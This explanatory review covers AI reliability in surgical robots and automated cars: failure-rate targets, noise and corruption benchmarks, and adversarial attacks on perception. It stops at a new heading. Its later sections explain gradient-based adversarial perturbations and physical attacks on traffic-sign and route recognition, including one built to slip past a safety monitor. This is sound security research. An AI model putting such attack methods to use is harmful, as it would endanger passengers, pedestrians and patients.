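# Reliability of AI in Surgery and Automated Driving under Noisy Inputs and Cyberattacks

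## What does it mean for an AI system to be reliable in surgery or driving?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, ventilators and car brakes, and engineers have spent decades learning to make them fail very rarely. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites an airline figure that, at the 2022 accident rate, a person who took one jet flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

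Machine learning came to such systems much later. Its methods derive a program's behaviour from data, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. Neural networks, the most successful of these methods, now interpret sensor data for driverless cars. In surgery they recognise organs and instruments on video, and in the laboratory they have moved a robot's instruments through parts of an operation. Fog, glare, blood or smoke can degrade the data these networks depend on, and an attacker can tamper with it. How much harm an error causes depends on where it enters the system and how later stages handle it.

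### From sensor to motion

When a cyclist crosses in front of an automated car at dusk, the car's camera records her as a patch of coloured pixels. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to produce a cloud of points with distances, and radar uses radio waves to measure her distance and how fast the gap is closing. A detection stage turns these readings into an object with a position, a label and a direction of motion. A prediction stage estimates where she will be over the next few seconds. The planner picks a path and a speed for the car, and the controller converts these into steering angle and brake pressure.

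*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes this sequence as a sense-plan-act loop and uses automatic emergency braking as its running example. In its account, neural networks usually do the sensing, while planning relies mostly on conventional control software. Prediction often relies on learned models too, and the National Academies call such models critical for self-driving cars. The paper's description of planning is now somewhat dated, since developers also build planners that learn from recorded driving. Some train a single network, called a learned policy, to turn sensor readings into actions. The last stage, which holds the steering at a commanded angle, generally remains conventional.

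A surgical AI system gets its images from an endoscope, a thin camera inside the patient's body. During a gallbladder removal, one frame might show the duct that the surgeon has to clip and cut, close to another that has to stay intact. A recognition network labels the tissue and tracks the instruments. According to the National Academies, most machine learning in surgical robotics is used for this kind of recognition, for identifying the current phase of the operation, or for learning one narrow skill such as suturing a cut. On the robots that hospitals use for such operations, a surgeon moves the instruments, so a wrong label misinforms a person who may notice the error. In experimental systems, a learned policy generates the motion and conventional motor controllers carry it out, so a wrong label can lead straight to a wrong cut.

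In both surgery and driving, each action the AI system takes changes its next input. A car that brakes late is closer to the cyclist in the next camera frame, and a gripper that pulls tissue aside alters the anatomy in view. Errors can therefore accumulate, which a test on recorded images will miss. A closed-loop test, in which the system's actions determine what it senses next, can catch these errors.

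### Reliable, safe, robust, secure

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly for a stated time or number of uses under stated conditions. If a suturing robot places 999 of 1,000 stitches correctly on the kind of tissue its makers specified, its estimated reliability is 0.999 per stitch. This estimate does not apply to other kinds of tissue.

The National Academies count a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting, and define risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A robotaxi that pulls over whenever a sensor drops out may be quite safe but provide poor service. Pulling over is an example of a minimal risk manoeuvre, the action that brings a failing system to a safe state. Surgery has no equally simple equivalent, because a robot that stops halfway through a cut leaves a patient who still needs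 the operation.

Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs differ from the expected ones, whether by accident or by design. A detector that finds nearly every pedestrian in clear weather but misses a third of them in fog is not robust to fog. Rueß and Burton formalize this idea as resilience. For an input x and a measure d of the distance between inputs, a network N is locally ε-resilient at x if N(x′) equals N(x), or stays similar to it, for every x′ with d(x, x′) < ε. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated size changes the output.

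Security is a system's ability to withstand deliberate interference. A surgical robot is insecure if an outsider can delay the surgeon's commands to it, even if it recognizes tissue flawlessly.

### Noise, shift and attack

Inputs can differ from what is expected in several ways, and each needs a different kind of test. A corruption is an accidental degradation of sensor data. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare that distorts a video image and manhole covers that produce spurious radar reflections. Smoke from a cauterising instrument similarly degrades an endoscope's image.

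Under distribution shift, the input data differ from the data the network was trained on, though they can still be clean. The National Academies report that models trained on images from one make of MRI scanner lose accuracy on images from another. They also describe a racing drone, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), that beat a national champion. After the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions beat it easily.

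An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that an attacker deliberately makes to cause the model to err. The attacker searches for a change that will do this, whereas random noise causes errors only by chance. In 2018, for example, researchers used stickers to get a network to read stop signs as speed limit signs.

A simplified detector shows why an attack can have a much larger effect than random noise, even when each pixel changes by the same amount. Suppose the detector multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight, adds the results, and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights are equal in size, but some are positive and some are negative. If every pixel changes by a small amount ε in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves in proportion to ε√n. An attacker who knows the sign of each weight can change every pixel by the same ε in the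 harmful direction, which moves the sum in proportion to εn. For an image of one million pixels, the attack moves the sum a thousand times as far as the noise does. Real networks are more complex, but the National Academies give the same explanation, that small changes to very many pixels add up to a large one.

Testing a system on a thousand noisy images can give a fair estimate of how often noise causes errors but provide very little information about attacks. Assessing the risk of an attack requires checking whether any change the attacker could make would be harmful. Engineers describe what the attacker knows, can change and wants in a threat model. The attacker knows the network's internal parameters in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack. Researchers therefore report both clean accuracy, measured on undisturbed inputs, and robust accuracy, measured under a specified attack.

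### Who is in control in late 2026

SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. Level 1 helps with steering or speed, and Level 2 with both, while the driver keeps watching the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions but may require the driver to take over. Level 4 needs no human within set limits of road, weather and speed, which are called the operational design domain. Level 5 has no such limits.

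The National Academies place the state of the art, and most cars on the road, between Levels 0 and 3. That range fits the cars people buy but leaves out robotaxis. Waymo's robotaxis, for example, are Level 4 because they carry passengers within defined service areas with nobody in the driver's seat. The company's crash record is based on rider-only miles, which are miles an automated vehicle drives without a human driver.

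Scales of autonomy for surgical robots resemble the one for driving. Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed the best-known one in 2017. At level 0, the robot only reproduces the surgeon's movements. At level 1, it assists, for instance by keeping an instrument out of a forbidden zone. At level 2, it performs a single task, such as suturing. At level 3, it proposes a plan for the surgeon to approve, at level 4 it makes decisions under supervision, and at level 5 it is fully autonomous.

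Hospitals remain near the bottom of this scale. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported in September that a surgeon at a console controls the camera and instruments of Intuitive's da Vinci robots and remains responsible for the procedure. A learned system has completed gallbladder operations, but only on tissue outside a living body.

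What "reliable" has to mean for an AI system depends on whether a person can step in when it fails. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) notes that a driver who can step in makes a failure controllable, so a fairly unreliable component may be acceptable. Today a surgeon at the console can do the same, but a robotaxi has no driver to step in and has to handle its own errors.

### How rarely may a system fail?

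The best-known reliability target comes from aviation, where each failure condition that could cause a fatal accident may occur at most once in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, designers want fewer than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together, and a large aircraft has perhaps 100 such failure conditions, so each is allowed one hundredth of that rate. European rules for large aeroplanes use the same figure, per flight hour, for the term "extremely improbable", according to the training firm Sassofia (2024).

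Cars have a slightly looser limit on failures. In Lohn's comparison of industries, the strictest automotive class, class D of the standard ISO 26262, corresponds to roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. This class includes inadvertent airbag deployment and some self-steering failures. Such rates suit random hardware faults, such as a broken wire. According to aviation's software standard, software errors can't be quantified in the same way, so 10⁻⁸ is at best a rough guide to what a neural network would have to achieve.

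Measured road deaths are a different kind of number because they show the level of risk people currently tolerate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, published its newest estimate on 10 November 2026. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 16,750 deaths for January to June 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives a rate of 1.10 for the whole of 2025. The fair comparison is with the first half of 2025, when the rate was 1.05, so the improvement is smaller than the drop from 1.10 to 1.02.

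At an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour, 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles is about three deaths per 10 million hours of driving. This rate is one possible baseline for an automated car, meaning the existing method or human performance we compare a new system with. It is not very demanding, because it includes drivers who are drunk, speeding or distracted.

### Thirty-six errors an hour

If a car processes ten frames a second, a detector that is right on 99.9% of frames makes 36 errors in an hour of 36,000 frames. Lohn calculated that at this frame rate, a network needs an accuracy of 0.99999997 per image to limit its errors to one in a thousand hours, which is still only the lowest of aviation's levels.

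Most of the 36 errors do no harm. If the network misses a cyclist in one frame, it usually detects her in the next, a tenth of a second later, and tracking software can carry her last known position across the gap. Suppose that harm requires five missed frames in a row. If errors are independent across frames, the probability of five in a row is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. With 36,000 possible starting points an hour, such a run would occur about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ times an hour, well below the aviation target.

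But errors are rarely independent. Whatever caused the first miss, such as low sun or an unusual silhouette, is probably still there in the next frame. If accuracy stays at 99.9% but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 36 hourly errors arrive in about 3.6 runs averaging ten frames each. Roughly two thirds of these runs last five frames or more, so the detector produces over two dangerous gaps an hour with the same accuracy. The five frames and the 90% are invented for illustration, but frame accuracy would not measure system safety under any plausible choice of numbers.

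A persistent perception error can contribute to a fatal crash, as it did in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an automated Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road at night. According to the National Academies, the perception system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. Extra frames did not help because the system kept failing on the same person.

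A second sensor also adds less reliability when its failures are correlated with the first's. Lohn points out that designers can meet a class D requirement with two class B components if the components are properly independent. A camera and a lidar are not fully independent, because the same fog can impair both. Lohn sees a similar problem in fleets. Cars that run identical software can share a fault, whereas the differences among human drivers give some protection against all of them failing in the same way.

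### The National Academies' judgement

An error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, but critical subsystems may need failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The National Academies call this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". George Pappas, who chaired their committee, says in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97%, whereas safety engineers would like 99.9999999%.

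The comparison is loose because it sets errors per photograph against a target that engineers normally state per hour, and because sorting photographs is a different task from finding cyclists. An unreliable component also does not necessarily make the whole system unreliable, as the independent errors in the example above show. Still, using a common unit would not bring the network much closer to the target, since a 5% error rate at ten frames a second comes to 1,800 errors an hour.

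The committee also gives reasons why more training may not close the gap. A network fits even its training data only approximately, and nobody can trust it on inputs that data does not cover. Such inputs are hard to recognise with existing methods. Engineers cannot find the gaps in coverage by inspecting a large network's internals, and attackers can exploit the network's sensitivity to small changes.

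Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers work differently, which makes this harder. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee, told Frueh that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. Pappas added that safety engineers restrict a system's domain until it reaches the required performance, whereas machine-learning researchers want one model that works everywhere.

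The committee proposes designing the surrounding system on the assumption that perception will sometimes be wrong. A car should slow down and gather more data when its detector reports high uncertainty. A runtime monitor, a component that checks inputs, outputs or commands during operation, can raise an alarm or hand control to a more dependable backup. The developer must then show that the whole system works, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

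## What does noisy sensing do to a learned system?

Weather, darkness, dirt and smoke commonly cause perception errors. NHTSA has investigated Tesla's driver-assistance software over crashes in poor visibility, and Waymo has issued a recall over flooded roads. Laboratory tests cover such conditions in more detail, but their results need careful reading because a simulated car can crash into a wall even when image scores drop only slightly.

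### What fog, darkness and smoke do to a sensor

Photons reach a camera's pixels at random. If a pixel collects N of them, the count fluctuates by about √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is also about √N. When dusk cuts the light to a hundredth, this ratio falls to a tenth, and brightening the image afterwards brightens the noise too. Glare delivers so much light that the pixel reaches its maximum value and records white, whatever was behind the glare. A raindrop or smear of mud on the lens hides or blurs the same patch in every frame.

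Fog scatters light, so the contrast of an object at distance d is multiplied by e^(−βd), where β grows with the density of the fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains, which makes β roughly 3 divided by the visibility. At a visibility of 100 metres, a camera records a sign 50 metres away with 22% of its normal contrast. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so if the fog weakens laser light to the same degree, 5% of the usual energy comes back. Droplets near the car also reflect part of the pulse, and the lidar may record them as an object. Raindrops and snowflakes cause false points in the same way.

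Radar waves are much longer than fog droplets are wide, so they pass through fog with little loss. Radar's main weakness is clutter, meaning unwanted reflections from guard rails, bridges and other metal. Many radars measure direction only coarsely, which makes it hard to tell a stopped car from a sign gantry above it.

An endoscope's lamp sits next to its camera, so smoke from a cauterising instrument scatters light straight back into the lens, as fog does with headlights. Blood covers tissue and instruments. *On the Robustness of Temporal Vision-Language Models for Surgical Endoscopy Videos* (Rashid, Imam and colleagues, 2026) adds lens fogging, glare from wet surfaces, shadows cast by the endoscope, and data packets lost during live transmission. *Learning dissection trajectories from expert surgical videos via imitation learning* (2025) lists fluid, fast instrument movement and poor focus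 as causes of blur.

### Why a network fails where a person may cope

A driver can recognise a stop sign by its shape, colour and place at a junction even when mist hides the lettering. A network learns whatever features separate the classes in its training images. If those images are clear, it may rely on sharp edges and fine texture, which noise and blur destroy first. Training corrects this reliance only if the data include enough degraded images, and they often include few. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) states that the only known remedy is to train on data from every possible road condition, and that complete coverage is very hard to achieve.

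More data can't help, though, if the corruption has removed the information. In *SegSTRONG-C*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that separates failures caused by lost information from those caused by a lack of training. They moved two instruments of a da Vinci robot in front of animal tissue, recorded the motion, and had the robot replay it with smoke from a fog machine, fake blood, a dimmer camera light, or different background tissue. Each degraded frame therefore has a matching clean frame with the instruments in the same position.

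Six networks trained only on clean video had to mark the pixels that belong to a surgical instrument. They were scored with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the marked and true areas divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect score is 1. Their average score fell from 0.95 on clean video to 0.92 with new tissue, 0.85 in smoke, 0.77 with blood and 0.73 in dim light. In smoke, networks sometimes marked white haze as an instrument, and with blood, they missed the parts of instruments it covered.

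Ding and colleagues then retrained two of the networks, UNet++ and Mask2Former, on video from all the conditions.

| Test condition | UNet++, clean training | UNet++, all conditions | Mask2Former, clean training | Mask2Former, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.958 | 0.956 |
| Blood | 0.931 | 0.966 | 0.750 | 0.938 |
| Smoke | 0.866 | 0.969 | 0.867 | 0.952 |
| Dim light | 0.782 | 0.941 | 0.741 | 0.910 |

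After retraining, smoke barely lowered either network's score, so nearly all of the earlier drop came from missing training data. Dim light still lowered the score by about 0.03 for UNet++ and 0.05 for Mask2Former, which suggests that some of the information was lost. The test set has only three recorded motions, but the pattern held for two quite different kinds of network.

Training a model on surgical images in general does not by itself make it robust to noise. SurgSAM2, a version of the general-purpose segmentation model SAM2 adapted for surgery, did worse than SAM2 itself on the clean, bloody and smoky video. *Representation-driven Endoscopic Visual Embedding Alignment for Latent Generation* (2026) describes a catastrophic loss of performance in EndoViT, an image encoder made for endoscopy, when its input images are corrupted.

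### How a corruption benchmark works

Researchers usually measure robustness to noise with a corruption benchmark. They take a labelled test set, apply C types of corruption at S levels of severity, and leave the correct labels unchanged. If A(c, s) is the accuracy under corruption c at severity s, the share of clean accuracy that survives is

R = [Σ_c Σ_s A(c, s) / (C × S)] / A_clean

An R of 1 means that the corruptions do not reduce accuracy on average. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced this kind of test in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruption types at five severities to ordinary photographs. Its main score uses errors instead of accuracies. For each corruption type, it divides the network's error, summed over the five severities, by that of an older network, AlexNet, and then averages the results. In 2023, Dong and colleagues extended the method to 3D object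 detection for driving, and Kong and colleagues built a similar benchmark, Robo3D.

Endo-C6, a 2026 benchmark by Rashid and colleagues, applies six corruptions to endoscopy video, all at one high severity. They tested three models that match video with text, which lets the models label a clip from a written description without training on that task. On clean video, the best of them, HecVLP, correctly named the phase of a gallbladder removal 44.4% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 32.5% with a fogged view, 19.0% out of focus, 17.4% with lost packets, 17.1% with sensor noise, 12.8% with motion blur and 7.3% in smoke. The mean of the six is 17.7%, so R is about 0.40.

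Smoke was the worst corruption here but fairly mild in Ding and colleagues' tests. The tasks and the strength of the smoke differ, so a drop measured on one benchmark doesn't carry over to another. The gallbladder test set also contains only five videos.

The ratio R can mislead when a model performs poorly even on clean clips. On a bowel surgery dataset in Endo-C6, the model SurgVLP scored 2.8% on clean clips and 3.9% on corrupted ones, so its R is high, about 1.4, although it performed very poorly on both. An average can also hide a single dangerous condition, which is why Rashid and colleagues report the worst corruption separately. After they adapted SurgVLP with a small set of labelled clean clips, its mean accuracy under corruption on the gallbladder videos rose from 12.6% to 38.3%, but its accuracy with motion blur was only 16.8%.

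### Shadows and reflections that look like lanes

Some natural disturbances leave the image sharp. The shadow of a fence or a line of tar over a repaired crack can look like a lane marking. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LanEvil++, a benchmark of such cases. It has 94 scenes in the driving simulator CARLA and 14 types of illusion, each at five severities. The types fall into four groups: shadows, reflections, road damage, and traffic that blocks the view of the lane.

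Seven lane detectors trained on clean simulated images were, on average, 5.3 percentage points less accurate with the illusions than without them. A predicted lane point counted as correct if it lay within 20 pixels of the true one. Shadows and reflections each lowered accuracy by about 7 points, traffic by 3 and road damage by 2.6. The mean loss was 2.5 points at the lowest severity and 19 at the highest.

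The size of the accuracy drop is a poor basis for choosing a detector. Illusions reduced SCNN's accuracy the least, by 4.1 percentage points, and GANet's the most, by 7.5. But GANet was still right on 80.6% of points with illusions, while SCNN was right on only 69.4% without them, so GANet is the better choice in both conditions.

Zhang and colleagues also asked four vision-language models built for driving questions about the scenes, and used ChatGPT to grade the answers. Scores fell by only 2 points on average, least with shadows and most with traffic. Answering questions about a road is a different task from finding the exact position of a lane, so this smaller loss doesn't mean these models would drive more safely.

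### An altered stop sign in glare and fog

Vassilev and colleagues, working at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tied their test to a concrete need, which is to recognise a stop sign early enough to stop. For a speed s in kilometres per hour, a reaction time r in seconds and a friction coefficient f, they calculate the stopping distance in metres as

sr/3.6 + s²/(250f)

At 30 miles an hour with a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (friction coefficient f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

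One study ran five standard object detectors on simulated approaches to a stop sign, and required their mean confidence to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres. A first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction. Fog and a low sun impaired detection most. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction, including signs with changed colour, contrast and texture.

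In clear weather, mean confidence in one such altered sign was about 0.40 at the stopping distance, after swinging up and down before settling at about 8 metres. It was again about 0.40 with the sun directly ahead, and 0.02 in thick fog with a low sun. The alteration alone was therefore enough to fail the test, the glare had no measurable further effect at that distance, and the fog removed most of the remaining confidence. Testing whether the alteration and the fog reinforce each other would require comparing these runs with runs using an intact sign in the same fog.

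The glare result is also doubtful because its setting places the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which Vassilev and colleagues elsewhere treat as night. Their rain results probably look better than they should, because the limit of 25.55 metres assumes a dry road even in a downpour. The detectors had also been trained on general photographs rather than driving data. The reported cases are selected examples, and many other scenarios caused no trouble, so the study shows which combinations can defeat a detector but doesn't give a failure rate for any kind of weather.

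In some of the worst cases, all five detectors missed the sign, so a monitor that raises an alarm when detectors disagree would not have raised one.

### A driving model that explains itself

Older detectors output boxes or lines, whereas a vision-language-action model outputs a planned path and a reason in words. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both at NVIDIA, tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model with 10 billion parameters. It uses camera images and the car's recent motion to plan 64 positions over the next 6.4 seconds, and it writes a short explanation, such as slowing down for a braking car ahead. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving clips, first clean and then under eight corruptions: sensor noise at four strengths, darkening, brightening, light fog, and heavy fog.

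The main measure is the average distance between the planned positions and the car's actual positions. On clean images this error was 2.00 metres, compared with 6.32 metres for a plan that continues straight ahead at constant speed. Heavy fog raised the error to 2.09 metres and the strongest noise raised it to 2.30. Darkening the images to 40% of their brightness raised it to 2.06, a change that isn't statistically significant.

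Some individual plans changed much more than these averages. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also measured how far each corrupted plan lay from the clean plan for the same clip. The distance exceeded 5 metres in 47% of clips under heavy fog and in 71% under the strongest noise. They consider 5 metres enough for a car at highway speed to leave its lane, and even cross several.

That reading is too strong. The measure squares the shifts at all 64 positions, adds them up and takes the square root, so a uniform shift of 0.63 metres gives a value of 5. The shift may also be along the road, as when the car brakes a little earlier. And because the model samples its words with some randomness, a fair baseline would be the distance between two plans for the same clean clip with different random seeds.

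The link between the model's explanation and its planned path is more convincing. The explanation changed in about a third of all corrupted runs, and in those runs the plan moved by 21.8 metres on the same measure, or very roughly 2.7 metres per position. Where the explanation stayed the same, the plan moved by 4.1 metres, or about half a metre per position. In one example, the explanation changed from keeping distance to the car ahead to keeping the lane because nothing needed attention, and the wrong explanation was worded as confidently as the right one.

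A changed explanation might therefore serve as a warning, but so far only in a laboratory, because detecting the change requires a clean copy of the same scene. It flagged 79% of shifts above 5 metres under the mildest noise and 63% under the strongest.

Following another car and stopping at signals were the two tasks that suffered most when the camera's view got worse. The error in following another car rose by up to 0.34 metres, although it was the smallest of any task on clean input, at 1.75 metres. High accuracy on clean input evidently does not predict whether performance on a task will hold up.

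### How well does synthetic corruption stand in for the real thing?

Nearly all of these results come from synthetic corruptions, added by software or rendered by a simulator. Real degradation changes several properties at once. Ding and colleagues point out that dim light makes an image both darker and noisier, because the camera raises its sensitivity. Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise to each frame independently, but a dirty lens or a fog bank persists from frame to frame. The CARLA simulator simplifies weather, and its camera produces no motion blur at high speed.

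Ding and colleagues trained the same two networks on clean video with computer-made smoke, red ellipses for blood and artificial darkening, then tested them under the physically staged conditions. We can compare the resulting gain with the gain from training on the staged video itself. For smoke, synthetic training gave UNet++ about three quarters of the staged-video gain and Mask2Former over nine tenths. For dim light, it gave both networks about 40%. For blood, it gave Mask2Former roughly half and UNet++, which had little to gain, almost nothing. Synthetic smoke thus seems a good substitute for fog-machine smoke, but synthetic darkness seems a poor substitute for a dimmed lamp. Neither comparison involved a living patient, and the instruments moved in free space without cutting anything.

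Instead of simulating degraded images, one could pick out degraded frames from real operations, as *Learning dissection trajectories from expert surgical videos via imitation learning* does with 593 blurred frames, but this introduces a different bias. Smoke appears when a hot instrument touches tissue, so smoky frames also show the instruments in particular places, and a test can't separate the effects of smoke and instrument position on errors. Replaying the same robot motion avoids this problem.

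Zhang and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how natural driving images looked on a five-point scale, and simulated images scored 3.89 against 3.98 for real ones. Neural networks are much more sensitive to the difference. Lane detectors trained on three real datasets had F1 scores, which account for both missed and false lanes, of between 48 and 58 on the simulated test set. Further training on clean simulated images raised the scores by 9 to 15 points. Those images contained no illusions, so the gain must come mostly from adapting to the simulator's scenes and graphics. The illusions lowered F1 by 10.5 points on average. The unfamiliar look of a simulation can therefore matter as much as the hazard under test, although Zhang and colleagues describe the gap as comparatively small. Their main comparison largely avoids the problem because they trained those detectors on simulated images from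 the start.

Vassilev and colleagues drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 miles an hour, the detectors' mean confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign and then recovered. At 25 miles an hour, it stayed near zero until the car was closer to the sign than its 19-metre stopping distance. These two runs confirm that the sudden losses of confidence seen in the simulation also happen on a road. Neither run tested the effects of fog or glare.

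### How errors grow in closed-loop tests

When a car steers towards a false lane line, its camera turns too, and the true lane may drift out of view. Small errors are enough to start this. Zhang and colleagues counted it as a failure when the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. At 45 miles an hour, the speed limit in their simulation, a steady heading error of about a third of a degree moves the car that far in that time.

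They ran OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system used on real cars, through eight of their scenes, five times each. Road damage had caused the smallest loss of any group in the image tests, at 2.6 points, but in the closed loop it pushed OpenPilot past the sideways limit in 92% of frames, and tyre marks led the simulated car into a wall. LMDrive, a driving system based on a vision-language model, exceeded the limit 77.5% of the time with illusions and 11.25% without. The two sets of results can't be compared directly, because neither system was among the models in the image tests and the scenes are few. But the contrast is large enough to show that a loss of a few points on still images doesn't guarantee a small effect on steering.

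The same team also built a tabletop version with two small robot vehicles, using overhead lamps to cast shadows and textured patches to imitate road damage. One vehicle, guided by a conventional lane detector, completed 32 of 40 runs without these illusions and 9 with them. The other, guided by vision-language models, completed 23 without them and 4 with them. These vehicles are crude, and the first chose only between left, right and straight on, twice a second. A better controller might smooth out some of the errors, so the figures are better evidence of how perception and control interact than of how often a full-size car would crash.

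The surgical benchmarks can't measure this kind of growth because the network's errors don't affect where the instruments are in the next frame. Ding and colleagues' robot replays a fixed motion, and Endo-C6 consists of recorded video.

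## How can an attacker make a driving or surgical system fail?

An attacker can deliberately cause the kinds of error that fog, shadows and smoke cause by accident. They can tamper with the scene in front of the camera, the sensor itself, a data link or internal network, or the training data and software that a developer installs. Each route requires different access. Putting a sticker on a stop sign takes a few minutes at the roadside, whereas altering a surgical robot's video requires control of the connection that carries it.

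*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on the perception of automated cars. In 41 of them, the attacker changed what the sensors received or reported. Attacks that needed no inside knowledge of the system mostly targeted cameras, while those on lidar and radar tended to assume such knowledge. Most studies used recorded data or simulators, and only some included physical tests. They are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often an attack would work on a moving car.

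### Why small changes can have a large effect

Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changes too small to see could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Let x be an image, y its correct label, and L(x, y) the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct answer. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i

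The limit ε on each δᵢ keeps the change hard to see. For a small δ, the loss rises by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where the gradient component gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises with input i. This sum is largest when every δᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ, which raises the loss by about ε Σ|gᵢ|.

For example, a linear classifier might take three brightness values between 0 and 1, multiply them by weights of 2, −3 and 1, and report a stop sign when the sum is above zero. For inputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.5, so it reports a stop sign. Brightening all three inputs by 0.1 leaves the sum at 0.5, because the weights add up to zero. An attacker who can also change each input by up to 0.1 lowers the first and third by that amount and raises the second. The sum becomes 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign.

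A change of 0.1 is visible to people, since it is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. With more inputs, a much smaller change is enough, as in the simplified detector described earlier. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the sum is 10, the attacker only needs to change each value by 0.0066, which is less than two brightness steps. Random changes of that size would typically move the sum by about 0.03.

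In a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point, so the attacker can take a small step, recalculate the gradient and step again, trimming the total change to stay within ε. This method is called projected gradient descent. It uses the same calculations as training, but adjusts the image to raise the loss instead of adjusting the weights to lower it.

These calculations require the network's parameters. An attacker without them can compute the change on a substitute network, and it will often work on the real target too. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation in 2019. They altered images slightly so that a network recognised a wrong class, then labelled the images with that class. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images still classified many normal images correctly. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to predict a class,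 although people don't notice them. If different networks learn the same patterns, one attack can work on several of them.

### Altered signs and other changes to the scene

An attacker who alters objects in a car's surroundings can't access the car's software and usually doesn't know which network it runs. The altered object has to cause the network to make errors from different distances and angles and in different light, so the attacker searches for a pattern that works across many views. The pattern can be easy to notice, because a driver who sees graffiti on a stop sign still reads the sign.

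The stop-sign stickers of 2018 were an early successful attack of this kind. By 2022, researchers had published three methods of hiding a sign with patterns that also worked on networks other than the one used to design them. They reported transfer rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, an average of 51.6%.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, rebuilt the three attacks and tested them on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They attached the printed patterns to stop signs and 25 mph signs, then drove past at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in sunny weather. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute network, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two (6.7%) succeeded in all three, and both hid the stop sign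 from the same car.

Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars stored each sign they detected until they passed its position, even if the researchers removed the sign for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are k such moments and the attack works at each with independent probability p, it hides the sign with probability pᵏ, which is 12% for p = 0.9 and k = 20. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 88% even for p = 0.1 and k = 20.

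These figures are only illustrative because successive frames aren't independent, but Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they rescored published attacks. Some hiding attacks had reported success rates of roughly 50 to 90%, but their rescored rates were 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the network's parameters.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car that the attacks fooled had it, and the one car without it resisted all six attacks. Differences between commercial networks and the academic substitutes probably matter as well. Each count of zero successes also comes from only three runs, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three one time in eight. More importantly, Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, although by their own analysis false signs are easier to achieve.

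*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a more ambitious attack than hiding a sign. The attacker drives ahead of an automated car and displays patterns that lead it to a destination of the attacker's choice. This worked on 34 of 39 pairs of original and false routes in simulation, and the researchers also demonstrated it on a physical platform. Both vehicles obey traffic lights and stop signs on the way, so a safety monitor that checks only for dangerous driving might miss the attack. Wang and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that the simulated success rate would carry over to commercial cars.

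### False signals to the sensors

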